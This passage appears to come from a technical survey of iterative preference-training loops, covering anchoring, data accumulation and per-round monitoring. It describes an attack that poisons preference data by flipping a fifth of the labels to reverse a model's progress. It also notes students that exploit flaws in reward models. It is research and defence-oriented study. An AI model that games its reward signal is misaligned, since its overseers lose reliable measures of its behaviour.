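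The runs with real data also fall far outside the theorem's sufficient condition. At the sharpness of choice used in the experiments, that condition allows less than one selected sample in ten billion, but these runs used one in ten. To support the claim that real tastes drift, Wei and colleagues cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions, but they chose their model's drift rates rather than measuring them in people.

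### Sabotage and interference

Some choices may not reflect anyone's tastes. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. Let φ be the share of malicious choices, u the exponential of the genuine reward and v the exponential of the reward that the attackers act on. With large pools, their update rule implies that one round changes the mean of u by

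(1 − φ) × variance(u) / mean(u) + φ × covariance(u, v) / mean(v)

The model still improves if the attackers' choices correlate positively with genuine users' preferences. If the correlation is negative, the result depends on how many attackers there are and how strongly they favor some answers over others. Suppose genuine users give short, medium and long answers weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the model starts out producing each length equally often. Attackers with the opposite weights must make half of all choices to stop progress in the first round, while attackers who always pick a long answer need to make only a quarter of them.

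In experiments on CIFAR-10, Wei and Zhang reversed an image model's progress by flipping a fifth of the preference labels. Simulated users ranked the ten classes from aeroplanes, which scored 10 points, down to trucks, which scored 1. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and trained on a selected half. With unaltered labels, it produced more and more aeroplanes. When an algorithm chose which 20% of the labels to flip, the model came to produce mostly the least popular classes, such as horses and ships.

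Flipping a fifth of the labels could do so much damage partly because a reward model trained on them selected all the images. It also mattered which labels were flipped. Flipping a random 20% left a reasonable share of aeroplanes and cars in one run, and the average reward rose in one repeat run and fell in another. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with unaltered labels and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five targeted attacks. An equal mix of the classes would score 5.5, so one round of attack roughly cancelled the effect of users' preferences.

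Mixing in real images pulled the output back toward the real data, where all ten classes are equally common, but not toward the classes users preferred. Wei and Zhang conclude that a limited amount of real data is not enough of a defence. This conclusion relies on the image experiments, because their theorem for mixed data gives only a lower bound on the reward. A negative correlation weakens that bound, but the reward itself may not fall.

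Honest choices can backfire too if models train on each other's outputs. For example, an image generator might learn from a captioning model's text while the captioning model learns from the generated images. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that two such models settle into a stable state if each round includes enough real data. In their analysis, training one model on a larger share of human-selected samples changes the other model's training data, which in turn affects the first model and can make it less aligned with its own users. In their experiments, too, more human selection did not always improve alignment. The proofs assume a loss function with a single minimum, which neural networks generally don't have.

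## How can the loop be anchored and checked?

How far a student can move from the original model depends largely on its anchor. A developer can keep the anchor fixed, replace it with the latest student at intervals, or make it a moving average that follows the student a little at every training step:

new anchor = (1 − μ) × old anchor + μ × student

The formula applies to the models' weights, and the rate μ is a small fraction such as 0.02.

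A fixed anchor is the cautious choice, but the reward levels off early. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 7B with REINFORCE and a KL penalty against the original model. The reward levelled off at −0.62 with a penalty weight of 0.1 and at −0.46 with a weight of 0.01. Without a penalty, the reward rose sharply, but the model's KL from the original reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps, mostly because the model had learned to exploit the reward model. With a moving-average anchor, the reward rose above both of the levels reached with a fixed anchor, and the weaker fixed penalty matched it only at low KL.

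### How fast should the anchor move?

In Sessa and colleagues' J-BOND runs on Gemma 7B, anchoring the student to a moving average of its weights, updated at a rate of 0.02, gave the same reward as anchoring it to a copy of itself renewed every 50 steps, and led to a clearly lower KL divergence from the original model.

They treat the two settings as roughly equivalent, but the anchors differ in age. A copy renewed every 50 steps is on average about 25 steps behind the student, while a moving average with a rate of 0.02 is about 49 steps behind. Part of the reduction in KL may therefore come from the older anchor rather than the averaging. Each setting also had only one run.

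On Gemma 2B, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.05 and then to 0.1 made the reward rise faster each time. Sessa and colleagues then fixed the rate at 0.05 and added an extra KL penalty with a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2. With heavier penalties, the student moved away from the original model more slowly and eventually got more reward for the same KL.

This extra penalty pulls the student toward the moving anchor, so it limits the student's speed and not its total distance. The equations that Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive for a moving-average anchor show why. Suppose the reward pushes the student a distance v at every step, and the penalty closes a fraction c of the gap between student and anchor. From one step to the next, the gap becomes (1 − μ − c) × gap + v, so it settles at v/(μ + c). The student's speed is then

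v − c × v/(μ + c) = v × μ/(μ + c)

With μ = 0.02 and c = 0.02, the student moves at half the speed it would have without a penalty. With μ = 0.1 and the same c, it moves at 83% of that speed. It stops only if the anchor is fixed (μ = 0), at a distance of v/c. If c exceeds 2 − μ, the pull is too strong and the gap grows without limit. The calculation assumes that v and c stay constant, which holds at best for short stretches of training. Still, a developer who wants a firm limit on distance needs more than a moving anchor, such as a second penalty against the original model or a fixed number of rounds.

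### When the anchor is also the teacher

In on-policy self-distillation, the model serves as its own teacher, and the evidence is mixed on whether and how to update that teacher during training. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a frozen teacher was stable but weak, that training diverged when the current student taught itself, and that a moving-average teacher did best. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026), a moving-average teacher also beat a fixed one, though scores dipped before they recovered. *VISD* (2026), on video reasoning, found a moving-average teacher smoother than one renewed every ten steps. But Kim and colleagues got better results on mathematics with a fixed teacher than with a slowly moving one, and Wang and colleagues did best with a teacher renewed every ten steps.

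Training length may explain some of the disagreement. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with twelve update schedules for 100 steps, then ran two of them for 300 steps.

| Teacher update | Accuracy at step 100 (%) | Accuracy at step 300 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2 steps | 22.5 | – |
| Every 10 steps | 66.9 | – |
| Every 50 steps | 75.5 | 0.0 |
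| Moving average, rate 0.04 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Never | 69.7 | – |
| Only after signs of progress | – | 80.6 |

The schedule that performed best at step 100 had failed completely by step 300. Its accuracy collapsed at step 189, which was 39 steps after a scheduled update. Guo and colleagues think that an update copied the student into the teacher while the student was in a bad state, and that the teacher then kept reinforcing that state. The moving average avoided a collapse, but its accuracy still fell from a peak of 79.8%.

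The last row shows the paper's own method. It updates the teacher only if enough steps have passed since the last update, the average reward has risen by a set margin, and the longest recent responses aren't too long compared with the average. It made three updates in 300 steps, compared with six for the 50-step schedule, and had the best final scores in biology, physics and tool use. Smaller differences in these results deserve little weight, because accuracy at intervals between 3 and 20 steps ranged from 59.6% to 67.3% with no clear trend.

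Preference distillation can borrow the practice of replacing the anchor only after a round has improved the model, but it needs a different test of improvement. A rising reward is good evidence on questions with known answers. A learned reward can rise because the student has found a flaw in it, and the new anchor would then inherit the behaviour that exploits the flaw. Developers should therefore base the decision to replace the anchor on a judgement that is independent of the reward.

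The schedules also differ in how much memory and computation they need. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a moving average takes up GPU memory for a second set of weights but adds no running time. For an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, the extra memory is about 16 gigabytes. The paper's alternative, keeping the teacher within a set distance of the original model, needs no new memory if the original is already loaded, but the original has to score every response. Best-of-N methods also need samples from the anchor. A fixed anchor, or one that changes only between rounds, can generate all its samples in one batch, whereas J-BOND's anchor changes at every step and has to generate two new responses for each prompt.

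### Going part of the way back

A developer can also pull the student back after a round. Ramé and colleagues built this into their method, WARP, which repeats three steps:

1. Two copies of the starting model train separately on the same prompts in different orders, each with its own moving average as anchor.
2. The developer merges the two changes in weights into one.
3. The next iteration starts only 30% of the way from the old starting point to the merged model.

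The two changes being merged are nearly perpendicular. If they are equally long, their plain average is only about 71% as long as either, which moves the model back toward its starting point. Ramé and colleagues instead interpolate along an arc, which preserves the length and gave higher rewards at slightly higher KL.

The third step relies on KL growing faster than reward. For a small change δ in the weights, the KL divergence is approximately δᵀFδ/2, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to each weight. Keeping 30% of the change therefore leaves about 0.3² = 9% of the KL. Reward grows roughly in proportion to a small change, so about 30% of the gain remains. Real changes are too large for these figures to hold exactly, but Ramé and colleagues found that KL fell proportionally more than reward.

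The trade-off between reward and KL improved in each of the five iterations. But in side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral, a larger open model, the successive students scored 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17, on a scale where 0 means equal quality and 1.5 means "much better" every time. The last two iterations took 20,000 of the 66,000 training steps and produced no improvement that these comparisons could detect.

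Interpolating back toward the original weights is also a weak remedy for a student that has already gone wrong. In Wolf and colleagues' loop, restarting from the original weights was safer, although interpolation improved considerably with a larger reward model.

### Keep the old data

If every round discards the previous data, each student inherits all its predecessors' errors. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues worked out the effect for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Each model in their chain learns from the noisy outputs of the one before. If e is the first model's expected squared error, the error of the nth model is

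new data replace old: n × e

new data join old: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e

When data accumulate, the ith batch makes up 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise adds e/i² to the squared error. The total never exceeds (π²/6)e, or about 1.64e. After ten rounds, the error is 10e with replacement and 1.55e with accumulation. The larger pool explains only part of this difference. If the latest model generated an equally large pool each round, the error would be 2.93e after ten rounds and would grow without limit.

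Gerstgrasser and colleagues confirmed the pattern with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on children's stories. Test loss rose over the rounds whenever new stories replaced old ones, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Accumulating data protected a face-generating model less well. Its error still rose slowly, and glasses and accessories disappeared from its pictures.

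*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) objects that even if a growing pool keeps the error bounded, it contains so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacing the data each round makes collapse inevitable in a Gaussian model, and argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome. But the guaranteed collapse can be very slow. With 100 effective dimensions and 10,000 samples per round, the paper's lower bound on the distance from the true distribution is 0.25% after ten rounds and 22% after a hundred.

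None of these results includes selection by preference, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues left for later work. In a preference loop, most old responses are worse than new ones, and fine-tuning on all of them would undo some of the progress. It makes more sense to rescore old responses with the current reward model and keep the best, much as Meta did for Llama 2. Old preference comparisons don't have this drawback, and pooling them worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, which used a large reward model in place of human judges. Training on accumulated data takes more compute. A developer who makes one pass over everything collected so far in each round will process 55 batches over ten rounds instead of 10.

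Human-written data limit drift but lower the reward somewhat, as the theorems on mixing showed, and such data don't prevent every side effect. In Han's loop with masked diffusion models, most of the dependence between words survived when half the data were real, but the end-of-answer marker still moved toward the beginning. Sumit and colleagues found that their model became badly underconfident when half the answers were reference answers. In a single run with a quarter reference answers, its confidence fell to 14 points below its accuracy.

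### What to log each round

No single metric can distinguish progress from drift, so each round needs several tests. The test prompts should stay out of training and remain the same from round to round, with a second set reserved for the final choice.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward beside an independent judge or new human comparisons | Overoptimisation, when only the proxy improves | Errors that the judge and the reward model share |
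| Win rate against the original model | Total progress | Further gains once the rate nears 100% |
| Win rate against the previous student | Progress in the latest round | Small losses that add up over several rounds |
| KL from the original model | How far the student has moved | Whether the move was an improvement |
| Accuracy over one and many tries | Loss of answers the model could sometimes find | Loss of different methods that reach the same answer |
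| Number of distinct strategies per prompt | Narrowing that varied wording conceals | Whether the lost strategies were worth keeping |
| Confidence minus accuracy | Growing overconfidence | Confidence in the wrong answers when the average is right |
| Average and longest responses | Padding, and early signs of collapse | Padding that replaces content without adding length |
| Tests for sycophancy and other unselected traits | Drift in the traits they cover | Other traits, or the same trait under a different system prompt |

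Human comparisons are the most expensive item, and smaller gains take more of them to detect. Suppose a developer accepts a new student only if the 95% confidence interval for its win rate lies above 50%. An observed win rate of 57% meets this test with about 200 comparisons, while 52% needs about 2,400. An AI judge makes large samples affordable, but it may share the reward model's bias toward long or flattering answers, so people should still check a sample of its judgments.

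Average scores can hide problems in the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and true rewards on 2,000 unseen instructions. The distributions first moved closer, then separated again at high KL divergence in every round, which the averages didn't fully show.

Logging KL takes little compute. The developer samples responses from the student, scores them with the original model in one pass, and averages log(student(y)/original(y)). For best-of-n loops, this average can be compared with a bound that Beirami and colleagues proved, which puts a perfect student at most 1.84 nats from the original after four rounds of best-of-2. A higher figure means that training has changed the student in ways that selection didn't require.

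The logged estimate shouldn't also be used as a training penalty, though. Zhang and Ba show that differentiating it directly gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty wouldn't restrain the model. The estimate that GRPO normally uses also has the right average value, but its gradient is that of forward KL instead of reverse KL.

Measuring calibration drift requires a well-calibrated starting model. The untrained model in Sumit and colleagues' experiment was already so overconfident that its raw calibration error rose by only 1.5 points over five rounds, which hid most of the drift. In the loop with half reference answers, the raw error fell by 7.2 points, although the model ended up severely underconfident.

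Response length may give the earliest warning. When Guo and colleagues updated the teacher every two steps, the longest responses began to grow relative to the average response about 12 steps before average length and entropy changed abruptly.

### Controls and repeated runs

A change from one round to the next could come from the preference signal, from extra training of any kind, or from chance. The developer can separate the first two by running a second loop with the same prompts, number of samples and training steps, but with responses selected at random. Changes that are equal in both loops didn't come from the preferences.

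The number of training steps can confound comparisons of how much entropy a model keeps. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, training once on each answer instead of twice preserved more entropy, but it also took half as many steps. To separate the two effects, they trained a third model twice on a random half of the answers, which takes as many steps as training once on all of them. This model kept 88% of its entropy per round, compared with 80% for the standard loop and 94% for training once, so the difference came partly from taking fewer steps and partly from not repeating answers.

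Both loops also need a comparison with the starting model, because a control can drift too. Han shows how this drift can mislead in studies of parallel sampling, where the usual control writes one token at a time. Suppose parallel sampling lowers a score by 10 points, while training error raises it by 6 points in the parallel loop and lowers it by 2 in the control. The loops then finish 4 and 2 points below the start, so they differ by only 2 points even though parallel sampling lowered the score by 10.

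Distinguishing a real effect from chance requires several random seeds. If the final scores of runs that differ only in seed have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one loop and one control has a standard error of 2.8 points. With four runs of each, it falls to 1.4. Sumit and colleagues decided in advance to promote any remedy that improved the ranking of right answers over wrong ones by at least 0.03. Training once on each answer met that threshold with one seed, but its average gain over three seeds was only 0.023. Amplification of the traits that Roe and colleagues implanted was even less repeatable, with only one of 170 fully repeated runs amplifying its trait again.

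Running a loop and its control with three seeds each takes six times as much compute as running a single loop. Few developers can afford that at full scale, so the realistic option is to do all six runs on a smaller model and run the loop once on the large one. The small runs show how much a measure varies by chance, but the large model may not drift in the same way.

### A worked example

In the following invented log, a developer runs four rounds of best-of-2 with a moving anchor. After each round, people who had no part in training the reward model make 1,000 comparisons of the new student with the original model and 1,000 with the previous student. "Strategies" is the average number of different approaches among 16 responses to a prompt.

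| Round | Proxy reward | Win rate against original (%) | Win rate against previous (%) | KL from original (nats) | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Strategies | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | – | – | 0.0 | 52 | 80 | 6.1 | 310 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 61 | 61 | 0.2 | 56 | 81 | 5.8 | 330 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 67 | 57 | 0.6 | 58 | 80 | 5.0 | 365 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 68 | 51 | 1.5 | 58 | 76 | 3.6 | 450 |
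| 4 | 1.80 | 66 | 48 | 3.1 | 57 | 71 | 2.4 | 590 |

Going by the proxy reward alone, the developer would choose round four. To compare the proxy with the human judgements, the developer can use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the win rates against the original into reward gaps, which are 0.45, 0.71, 0.75 and 0.66 for rounds one to four. Measured this way, each round's gain was about three quarters of the proxy's gain in round one, 58% in round two and 11% in round three. In round four, the proxy rose while the reward gap based on human judgements fell.

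Before starting, the developer had written down a rule for when a new student could replace the kept checkpoint. The student must beat that checkpoint in the human comparisons, with the whole 95% interval for its win rate above 50%. It must also retain at least 75% of the original number of strategies, and its pass@16 must be no more than 3 points below the original. If a student fails either of these last two conditions, the loop stops.

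Round one passes easily. Round two also passes, with a win-rate interval of 54% to 60% and 82% of the original strategies remaining. In round three, the interval drops to between 48% and 54%, only 59% of the strategies remain, and pass@16 is 4 points below its starting value. The developer should stop after round three and keep the student from round two.

Round three has the highest win rate against the original, but it leads round two by 1 point, and the standard error of that difference is about 2 points. There may still be a true gain of a few points, but it would have to outweigh the lost variety and answers that are 23% longer.

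In the other columns, KL reaches 1.5 nats in round three, above the limit of 1.20 for a perfect student, so selection alone can't account for the movement. If three control loops with random selection end with 5.2 to 5.6 strategies after four rounds, then most of the narrowing comes from selecting by reward rather than from repeated training. Since answers get longer just as people stop agreeing with the proxy, the developer could collect new comparisons between long and short answers from the round-two student, retrain the reward model and rerun round three.

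Before releasing the round-two student, the developer should test it once more on the reserved prompts, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If four students were equally good and each measured win rate had an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the highest would exceed the true win rate by about 1.5 points on average.
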